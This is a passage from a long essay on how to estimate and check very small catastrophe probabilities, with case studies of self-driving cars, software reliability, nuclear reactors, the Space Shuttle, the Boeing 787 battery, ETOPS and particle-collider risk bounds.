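*Certified Control* (2021) cites the equivalent figure for self-driving cars. They would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate is lower than human drivers'. The human rate is about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo, the leading operator, claimed to have driven 20 million miles at the time.

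*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that such calculations assume every mile carries the same risk and events in one mile do not affect the next. However, a software update or a move to busier roads can change the risk per mile. The same arithmetic limits what sampling can show about rare outputs of language models. A record without failures is even weaker evidence of safety if a failure would have left nobody to record it.

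### Proving software reliable

Software fails because of design faults rather than wear, so redundancy and component records help less than they do for hardware. Two papers from 1993 examined whether anyone could show that software met the aviation standard of around one failure per billion hours.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They allowed an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the same testing would take 1.3 years. But flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot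 shorten the time this way.

Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not help much either. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

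Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. The system fails when at least two versions are wrong together. If the versions fail independently, the chance of system failure is about one in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

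In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and far more failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this can happen even when the teams writing the versions never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, another is therefore more likely to fail on it too.

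Although experiments like this can refute independence in unreliable programs, they cannot confirm that very reliable programs fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in ten billion. If the true chance were one in ten million, a thousand times higher, a 100-year test would still probably produce no coinciding failures.

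Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives. An observer with no prior belief who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should expect a 50 percent chance that it will run for another 1,000. That observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to expect a median of a billion hours until failure. A developer's good record adds little, since even if all ten previous products met their targets, the same reasoning gives a one in twelve chance that the next will miss its target.

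They did not conclude that the target itself was unreasonable. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

### Using prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it, from its design, its developers and similar products. Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference to use such evidence without requiring a complete prior distribution. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

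Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an assessor who is 75 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and needs to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If tests are independent, the worst case puts the 75 percent at exactly one in 100,000 and the other 25 percent just above the limit. After n tests without failure, the assessor's confidence is at least:

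0.75(1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.75(1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.25(1 − 0.0001)^n]

This method reaches 95 percent confidence after about 20,500 tests, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. With 90 percent prior confidence, about 8,300 would be enough. But if the limit is one in a billion and the assessor is 75 percent confident of a rate of one in ten billion, the method still requires about two billion tests. Prior evidence can replace testing only to the extent that it is strong, and for rates this low it must support a claim that nobody can check directly.

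Doubts about independence make the problem worse. In the same example, Salako and Zhao let the assessor suspect that test results are positively correlated, perhaps because the tests are unusually easy or the checking program misses failures. Clean results then raise confidence at first but eventually lower it, because a very long run without failure starts to suggest a faulty test more than a good system. As a result, a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence in the system than none.

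The results are better for software simple enough that it might contain no faults. An assessor who is 70 percent confident that a reactor protection system is fault-free will not lose confidence as it passes more tests without a failure. But if the assessor also sees a 10 percent chance that the tests are correlated, then in the worst case that confidence will never exceed about 87.5 percent, however long testing continues.

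Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and stood by its main message. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could prove, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulator and the program that judged the results were correct. They also gave more weight to the probability that software is free of faults, because good development practice supports that claim more directly than it supports any particular failure rate. Requirements had also become stricter, from one failure in ten million demands for the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor to one in a billion for a proposed British reactor.

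More recent methods allow a system to enter service while some uncertainty remains, and try to limit the harm while evidence accumulates. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) calls this "confidence bootstrapping". A company might begin with a few self-driving cars and add more only as their record supports a prediction of safe operation over the next period. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), conservative Bayesian inference can provide a lower bound on the chance of no failure in each period. This approach suits car crashes better than catastrophes, because the first failure may itself be the catastrophe.

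Evidence from one setting can also support a claim about another, but only with a further assumption. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that has a record from autumn and winter and will drive in spring and summer. The assessor must judge how likely it is that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old.

### What sensitivity analysis can and cannot find

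A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation with different inputs to see which ones change the answer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, distinguish two uses of such comparisons. An analyst can measure the gap between the highest and lowest results to see how much the uncertainty matters, or check only whether the worst result is acceptable. Salako and Muhammad warn that the most cautious assumptions for one claim may not be the most cautious for another.

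For the two safeguards at the start of this section, halving or doubling both failure rates gives:

| Failure rate of each safeguard | Both fail, no shared causes in the model | Both fail, 5 percent of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 400,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 100,000 |

If the model includes shared causes, an analyst can also vary the fraction of failures they account for. Raising that fraction from 1 to 10 percent makes the estimated risk almost ten times higher, so the plant would gain more from separating the safeguards than from refining the estimate of the small risk from independent failures.

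Varying the component rates within this range cannot reveal shared causes that the model leaves out. The highest result in the middle column is still 125 times lower than the one in 200,000 that a 5 percent shared fraction would give. Running the model thousands of times with random inputs would produce a range of estimates centered on the wrong answer. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb also had a range, but the real yield fell far outside it because their calculations left out the lithium-7 reactions.

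Comparing different models helps only if at least one includes the missing cause. An analyst can instead add an allowance for causes that nobody has listed. An allowance of one in a million would far exceed the independent estimate of one in 100 million, much as the correction for a flawed argument does. The analyst can't determine the size of this allowance from the model, and so needs other evidence, such as how often similar systems have failed in ways that earlier assessments left out.

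## Accident records compared with earlier estimates

Analysts can look for what earlier assessments left out by comparing predicted accident rates with later events. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) count three commercial reactor accidents in which a core melted, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study predicted for American plants.

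### Reactors

Most of this gap came from omissions in the estimates. The Three Mile Island accident progressed to a core melt mainly because the control room had inadequate diagnostic equipment, which the 1975 study had not considered. At Chernobyl, operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk, though they note that some would disagree. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the predicted one in 20,000, but a single accident would also fit rates several times higher or lower.

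Manufacturers give much lower figures for newer designs. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the physicist M.V. Ramana on two of these designs. Areva estimated one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for each of its EPR reactors, and Westinghouse estimated about one in two million years for its AP1000. The next table shows how likely three or more accidents would have been if every reactor in the world had shared a given accident rate and accidents were independent.

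| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the NRC's guideline) | 1.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 20,000 (the 1975 prediction) | 0.75 | 4% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1.6 million (the EPR estimate) | 0.009 | 1 in 7 million |

Three accidents therefore do not refute a rate of one in 10,000. They show that the EPR figure is too low for the world's past reactors, though Areva never claimed that it applied to them.

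*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core damage events, depending on whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one event or three. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least three events is 19 percent, and the chance of at least five is 2 percent. However, this calculation treats the events as independent, although a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima.

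Statistical studies also define an accident in different ways. Rose and Sweeting (2016) counted core melts and found one per 3,704 reactor-years, or about four in the worldwide record. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of nuclear accidents, so they relied on data from the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 events that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. These include accidents at mines and during transport as well as at reactors. To estimate a rate, they used only events that cost at least $20 million, counting each death as a $6 million loss.

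| Study | Event | Rate per reactor-year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | Core melt at a commercial reactor | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| Rose and Sweeting | Core melt | 1 in 3,704 | 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 1,400 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Nuclear event costing at least $20 million, since 1990 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 450 to 1 in 220 |

The intervals for core melts follow from the standard formula for small counts, and the last one from the standard error that Wheatley and colleagues report. Their interval is much narrower because they have far more events, but most of those events are far less serious than a core melt, so they have to extrapolate the sizes of losses to estimate the risk of disasters. They fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.55, so the average loss depends largely on the assumed maximum loss. Fukushima alone accounts for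 nearly 60 percent of the damage in their data. They estimate a 50 percent chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, whereas *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) gives 60 to 150 years for the same chance.

Rose and Sweeting expected more than one further core melt within a decade. With about 400 reactors running, their estimated rate gives roughly a one in three chance of no core melts in that time, so a decade without one would not have refuted their estimate.

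Defenders of reactor assessments argue that it is unfair to compare them with accidents of every kind, because many assessments cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. Wheatley and colleagues describe this defence but reject the conclusion that statistics are useless here. The defence is reasonable, but it also means that a regulator cannot treat the estimate from such an assessment as the plant's total risk.

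The other reply is that old designs and modern plants should not be counted together, because the industry changes its plants after each accident. After Three Mile Island, operators got full-scale simulators of their own control rooms, and Fukushima prompted designs that can cool a reactor for long periods without mains or generator power. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* reports that core damage frequency in the United States fell fivefold between 1992 and 2005, to an estimated one in 20,000 to one in 50,000 per reactor-year in the early 2000s.

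The accident record cannot show whether such an improvement occurred. Two of the three core melts happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years and one in the next 11,000. But even at a constant rate, there would be an 18 percent chance of at least two of the three falling in that early period. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign of learning, depending on the database, but with so few accidents they could easily have missed it.

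Excluding old plants also leaves less evidence about the new ones. By the rule of three, supporting Areva's figure would take 4.8 million reactor-years without core damage, or 12,000 years of operating 400 reactors.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about one in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. The Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* gives a different official estimate from before the accident,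 one in 10,000, as recalled by a NASA director.

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The loss rate was about one in 68 flights, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about one in 550 to one in 19. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was 39 percent under the engineers' estimate of about one loss in 100 flights, and about one in a million under the managers' estimate of one in 100,000.

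No accident record supported the managers' figure. NASA argued in one document that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability was close to one or ought to be. NASA's range safety officer had counted failures of earlier solid-fuel rockets and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought that one failure in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below one in 100 but probably not to one in 1,000. The Shuttle used two such boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

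The Shuttle's 24 successful flights, which managers also cited, show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk was below about one in eight. Some of those flights had also produced precursors, which are lesser events that contain some of the steps of a catastrophe. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints, on one flight a third of the way through the radius. Because a seal had failed in tests only when cut three times as deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the damage was a warning that the engineers did not understand the joint.

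Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model and thirty years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at important points in the programme, and put it at one in 12 for the first flight. According to collectSPACE, NASA's safety office put the risk at one in nine for each of the first nine flights and one in ten for the next sixteen. Hamlin found little improvement over those 25 flights, because nobody had yet identified the main causes of risk. Some later changes made the Shuttle more dangerous. Benjamin and colleagues report that the risk rose by about 80 percent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank and more foam began to strike the orbiter.

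These retrospective figures are model results. If they are right, the Shuttle had only a 7 percent chance of safely completing the 24 flights before Challenger, so the true early risk may have been somewhat lower. But a useful estimate was possible without hindsight. Benjamin and colleagues compare Hamlin's results with predictions that include Weatherwax's one in 35, which is within a factor of two of the final loss rate, and Wiggins's range of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

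### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston's airport. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after the same model of battery failed in flight. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, compares these events with Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent, releasing gas or electrolyte, about once in 10 million flight hours, but the 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed.

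At Boeing's estimated rate, the chance of two such events in that time was about one in 74,000. The observed rate was one per 26,000 hours, almost 400 times the estimate. With only two events, the observed rate is uncertain by a wide margin, but even the lower end of its 95 percent interval is more than 40 times Boeing's estimate.

The estimate relied on about 14,000 industrial cells from the same manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. A 787 carries two of these batteries with eight cells each, so one venting in 10 million flight hours means one in 160 million cell-hours. The industrial cells could have supported that rate after about four years of continuous operation without a failure. But this evidence would have been about industrial use, and GS Yuasa's analysis did not examine whether the cells on the aircraft would operate under similar conditions.

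Boeing also assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would make only that cell vent, without a fire. It therefore identified overcharging as the only known way for the battery to vent with fire, and designed the system so that overcharging would occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In Boston, the battery had not been overcharged, but a short circuit in one cell overheated the other seven.

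The assumption came largely from a single test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a development battery. The cell smoked, but its neighbours did not vent. GS Yuasa ran the test at a typical flight temperature, well below the battery's maximum, and did not repeat it on the final design. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that the test battery also lacked the ground wire used in the aircraft, and that the wire's absence had kept the failure from developing further.

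This case also had precursors. A development battery caught fire during a test in November 2006, and a cell in another vented in July 2009. The NTSB thought the 2009 test should not have reassured anyone about a failure spreading between cells, because it was not designed to study that.

Boeing redesigned the battery and put it in a steel enclosure that vents outside the aircraft. When a battery failed in a parked 787 delivered after these changes, Japan's civil aviation authority (JCAB) found no damage next to the enclosure. The enclosure can protect the aircraft even if the new estimate of cell failures is also wrong.

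### Long flights on two engines

Aviation also provides an example of a low failure rate that regulators could check. US rules had long kept twin-engine airliners within an hour of a suitable airport in case an engine failed. In 1985, the FAA began letting some of them fly farther away under a programme called ETOPS (FAA, 2003).

Under the FAA's *Appendix K*, a combination of aircraft and engine normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours of operation worldwide to qualify by service experience. Its rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, averaged over twelve months, must be no more than 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, 0.02 for flights up to 180 minutes, and 0.01, or one shutdown in 100,000 engine-hours, beyond that (FAA, 2007).

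Defense Daily reports that the fleet had achieved a rate of 0.01 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours in recent years, half the maximum allowed for 180-minute operations. For eight-hour flights on twin-engine aircraft, that is one shutdown in about 6,200 flights. A fleet making 1,000 such flights a day would accumulate 5.8 million engine-hours and about 58 shutdowns a year, or roughly one a week. One year of data would give a 95 percent interval of about 0.0075 to 0.013 per 1,000 engine-hours, precise enough to show whether the rate has doubled.

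This estimate is more reliable than those for the Shuttle or the 787 battery because engine shutdowns are common enough to count, and an aircraft can normally land safely after one. The data also come from the same engines on the same aircraft, and the FAA can respond if the rate rises after approval. But at 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the minimum of 250,000 engine-hours would produce only five expected shutdowns, so the longer approvals depend heavily on continued monitoring.

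However, a low shutdown rate does not establish the chance of losing both engines. If each engine shuts down independently at a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 hours, the chance that one shuts down and the other follows during a three-hour diversion is about one in 200 million flights. At 1,000 flights a day, that many flights would take more than 500 years. If one shutdown in a hundred had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the risk would be about one in 600,000 flights. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) therefore also covers dangers such as fuel exhaustion, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure.

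The FAA can accept fewer service hours for a new aircraft without a long record if the applicant has compensating evidence, such as experience with another aircraft. But evidence from one system may not apply to another, and Boeing and GS Yuasa misjudged this with the battery.

### How far one accident should move an estimate

The 787 battery is also an example of how to update an estimate after a single accident. Suppose that before the aircraft entered service, a regulator assigned a 90 percent probability to Boeing's figure of one venting in 10 million hours and a 10 percent probability to a rate a hundred times higher, one in 100,000 hours.

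Over 52,000 flight hours, the chance of exactly one event is about 0.5 percent at Boeing's rate and 31 percent at the higher rate. Bayes' rule multiplies each chance by the prior confidence in that rate:

0.10 × 0.309 / (0.10 × 0.309 + 0.90 × 0.0052) ≈ 0.87

After one event, the regulator should be 87 percent confident in the higher rate. The average estimate rises about eightfold, from one in 920,000 hours to one in 115,000. The next table repeats the calculation for regulators who start with less doubt.

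| Initial confidence in the higher rate | After no events | After one event | After two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 38% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 6% | 86% |

One event changes the regulator's doubt much more than 52,000 hours without any, which would only lower it from 10 to 6 percent. But a regulator who had no doubt would never change the estimate, however many batteries failed. The result also depends on which alternative rate the regulator considers. If it had been one in a million hours instead of one in 100,000, the first event would have raised confidence in it from 10 to only 51 percent.

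The FAA's response was similar. It announced a review of the 787 four days after the Boston fire and grounded the US fleet after the second failure. The updated figure applies only to the original battery. The old failures were weaker evidence of how often Boeing's redesigned battery would fail. The nuclear industry makes the same argument about accidents at its older reactors.

### Which estimates people compare

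People remember the estimates for the Shuttle and the 787 battery because they proved wrong. Officials rarely investigate a battery that works as its maker predicted. Suppose engineers make 2,000 estimates of serious aircraft failures, 20 of them are a hundred times too low, and three of those 20 lead to accidents. Someone who reads only the accident reports will see three estimates, all of them bad, although 99 percent of the 2,000 were sound.

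An estimate that nobody has disproved may still be wrong, because a fleet can fly for decades without revealing that a one-in-a-billion figure is ten times too low.

One remedy is to study every system in a class. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) reports that new rockets have failed much more often on their early flights than risk assessments predicted. Such assessments usually model a mature vehicle, after testing and early flights have exposed its main faults. Benjamin and colleagues found that the initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family and three times for the American Atlas. The Delta had almost no gap because its designers had replaced unreliable parts of the earlier Thor rocket, which had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year.

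Based on these cases, Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin for unknown or underestimated risks. It ranges from zero for a system with at least 125 flights and a stable failure rate to nine times the known risk for a novel system built under extreme time pressure. This usefully quantifies past omissions, but the team deliberately looked for programmes with a history of accidents or near misses, and most of their data come from rockets that failed at least once in a hundred launches. Even the largest of these margins would have been far too small for the 787 battery.

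One well-known estimate erred in the other direction, by overstating the risk. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes a General Electric study for NASA that put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home at less than 5 percent. Six of the seven Apollo missions that attempted a landing succeeded. According to the magazine, the experience strengthened NASA's preference for careful design over numerical risk analysis, and the agency was still neglecting such analysis when it built the Shuttle.

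The worldwide reactor count includes every commercial plant, so researchers don't choose which failures to study. But an accident can prompt them to start counting, which can make the estimated rate too high. Rose and Sweeting did their study after Fukushima. A similar count of core melts just before it would have found two accidents instead of three, a rate of about one per 7,000 reactor-years. Regulators could avoid this bias by deciding in advance which plants to include and when to update the count.

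## Cases in which the same risk was estimated more than once

Accidents are too rare to test most very small probability estimates, but researchers can compare estimates of the same risk. If two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, at least one is wrong by a factor of thirty or more. Such disagreements have arisen over particle colliders, biological laboratories and nuclear reactors.

### Strangelets and the Brookhaven collider

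In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that contains strange quarks as well as the two types found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nearby nuclei, and might keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

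The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger. They finished by the end of September and saw no reason for delay, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). A revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), lists four conditions that would all have to hold for a disaster: strange matter is stable in bulk, small strangelets last long enough to do harm, their stable form is negatively charged, and a collision produces a strangelet.

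The physicists had good reasons to doubt all four. Searches had found no stable strange matter. Theory suggested that small lumps of it, called strangelets, would fall apart, and that any stable form would almost certainly be positively charged. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and remain harmlessly in matter like an ordinary nucleus. The collisions are also much too hot for a strangelet to form easily.

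Jaffe and colleagues also estimated how often a collision would produce a dangerous strangelet. In earlier experiments, each extra proton or neutron in a clump of particles had cut the yield about fiftyfold, and they put the cost of each unit of strangeness at another factor of five. A negative strangelet the size of a 20-particle nucleus would need about 18 additions to a starting pair, and 22 units of strangeness:

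0.02^18 × 0.2^22 ≈ 10^−46

RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one such strangelet was about 2 × 10^−35. This was a high estimate because it assumed that the quarks would always rearrange themselves into strange matter. Most models also predicted that strangelets would form more easily at lower energies, where searches had found none. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that RHIC could be dangerous only if several robust arguments all failed, and that theory alone was enough to rule out the danger.

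### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists also had evidence from cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei that have been striking the Moon for billions of years, some at energies as high as RHIC's. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

A risk estimate based on the Moon's survival depends on which natural collisions are considered similar to those at RHIC. Gold is rare in cosmic rays and on the Moon, so Jaffe and colleagues considered iron as a substitute, and lower energies as well as RHIC's own. They also had to allow for the speed of any strangelet produced. A nucleus that hits the Moon produces fast fragments, and a fast strangelet would probably break up before it stopped, whereas a head-on collision at RHIC could leave one almost at rest.

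Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, thought the difference in speed might invalidate the Moon argument altogether, so they looked at natural head-on collisions, which occasionally happen between cosmic rays in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in interstellar gas, end up in newly formed stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae.

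Let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. From the rate of collisions in space, Dar and colleagues calculated that a typical star would contain about 10^16 × p strangelets. A galaxy has about 25 billion stars, formed over about 10 billion years, and astronomers see at most about five supernovae per galaxy per thousand years. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could cause no more than half that number, or 0.0025 a year, without anyone noticing:

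25 billion × 10^16 × p / 10 billion years < 0.0025 per year

The analysis of about 30 steps mentioned earlier gives a probability of disaster per collision of p < 10^−19. At 20 billion collisions a year, the chance of disaster is below two in a billion per year.

The next table converts the bounds to ten years of running. The first four rows come from Jaffe and colleagues and the last two from Dar and colleagues. Their Moon figure, in the last two rows, leaves out the break-up of fast strangelets.

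| Evidence | Natural collisions treated as equivalent to RHIC's | Upper bound over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon | Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 in 100 billion |
| Survival of the Moon | Gold on iron, lower energy | 2 in a million |
| Survival of the Moon | Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Survival of the Moon | Gold on iron, RHIC energy | No useful bound |
| Survival of the Moon | Lead on lead, RHIC energy | About 2 in 1,000 |
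| Rate of supernovae | Lead on lead, RHIC energy | 2 in 100 million |

All six rows concern the same machine, and the first five also rely on evidence from the Moon. Jaffe and colleagues took the lowest bound most seriously because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and considered iron a reasonable substitute for gold. That bound therefore depends on the theory it was meant to support.

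The supernova bound has a similar weakness. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, could do damage at RHIC but decay harmlessly in space. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) lists further possibilities, including that strangelets might react harmlessly with hydrogen, the main gas in space, but dangerously with heavier nuclei on Earth. Kent was acting as devil's advocate and did not claim that any of this was likely. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that no purely empirical bound could hold under every worst-case assumption, but replied that the assumptions needed to escape the bounds were contrived and, even if true, would not make strangelets any easier to produce.

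### Kent's correction

The first version of the Brookhaven report drew a stronger conclusion from the Moon's survival, describing two of its bounds, one of them about one in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003) wrote in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this description obviously did not apply to a risk of destroying the Earth.

In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how the mistake had happened. The physicists had calculated that if a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then have been about e^(−10,000), which is practically zero. This rules out a near-certain catastrophe, but a safety review must also rule out an unlikely one. If the chance of catastrophe at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of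 dangerous strangelets on the Moon would fall from 10,000 to one, and the chance of survival would be:

e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

The Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving even if the risk were one in 10,000, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size. By the rule of three, the upper bound at 95 percent confidence would be three in 10,000.

Kent also multiplied the bounds by the world's population of six billion. The ten-year supernova bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the revised report's bound of one in 100,000 allows up to 60,000. He argued that nobody would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova bound, called this multiplication "absurd". His objection has some force because, as Kent stressed, the true risk may be zero. But if the bound is the only evidence of safety, a regulator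 has to ask whether a risk of that size would be acceptable. Dar and colleagues misread their own bound when they wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. At two in a billion per year, the bound reaches one over that period, so it does not rule out even near-certain destruction.

After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions, improved their bounds tenfold and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. They now based their case on theory. Kent considered this defensible but different from the case that had helped RHIC win approval, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get approval again. In April 2003, the laboratory's website still linked to the original report.

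Kent's article also contained an error: he had doubled the highest of the Brookhaven bounds when copying it. The error stood for twelve years, until he corrected it in 2015 after the legal scholar Eric Johnson asked about the figures. It did not affect his argument.

### Observer survival bias

Some physicists also worried that a collision might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space changes to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. In 1983, Hut and Rees calculated that about 10^47 comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions by that number gave a bound of 2 × 10^−36, by far the lowest in the report.

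Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out a flaw in inferences from our own survival. Even if vacuum decay typically destroyed a region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would be living in a region that had escaped. Observers find their own region intact with probability one whether such disasters are common or rare, so we cannot infer from our survival which is true.

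Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that was not biased by the fact that observers can exist only where no catastrophe has yet happened. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it had destroyed much of space. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such catastrophes occur less than once in 1.1 billion years on average. They took natural collisions to be at least 1,000 times more likely than accelerators to trigger one, and so put the risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion per year.

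Kent disputed this as well. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he argued that nothing can be inferred from the date about hazards that can destroy a planet only after it has formed, such as asteroids or strangelets, because early and late planets then have the same chance of surviving any given period. He added that under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, natural collisions were only ten times more dangerous than accelerators. That change alone would raise the bound to one in ten billion. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and two others for finding loopholes in the first version. They use the formation date mainly to bound the risk of vacuum decay, and rely on old stars and other planets for hazards that spread more slowly.

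Ord and colleagues count survival bias as a significant flaw that experts missed for five years while RHIC was running. It most weakened the bound on vacuum decay, the lowest number in the report, because that bound depended entirely on our own survival. The supernova bound mostly avoided the problem, since astronomers could have watched distant stars explode without being harmed.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

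Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* traces how the safety argument for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) changed several times before the machine started in 2008. In 1999, physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that the LHC might do so if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed in a black hole. After a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it in 2004, CERN commissioned a new analysis that would not depend on that theory.

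Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, first argued on general grounds that TeV-scale black holes would evaporate. In quantum theory, an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law applies to a black hole made from ordinary particles. Such a black hole should last only about 10^−27 seconds.

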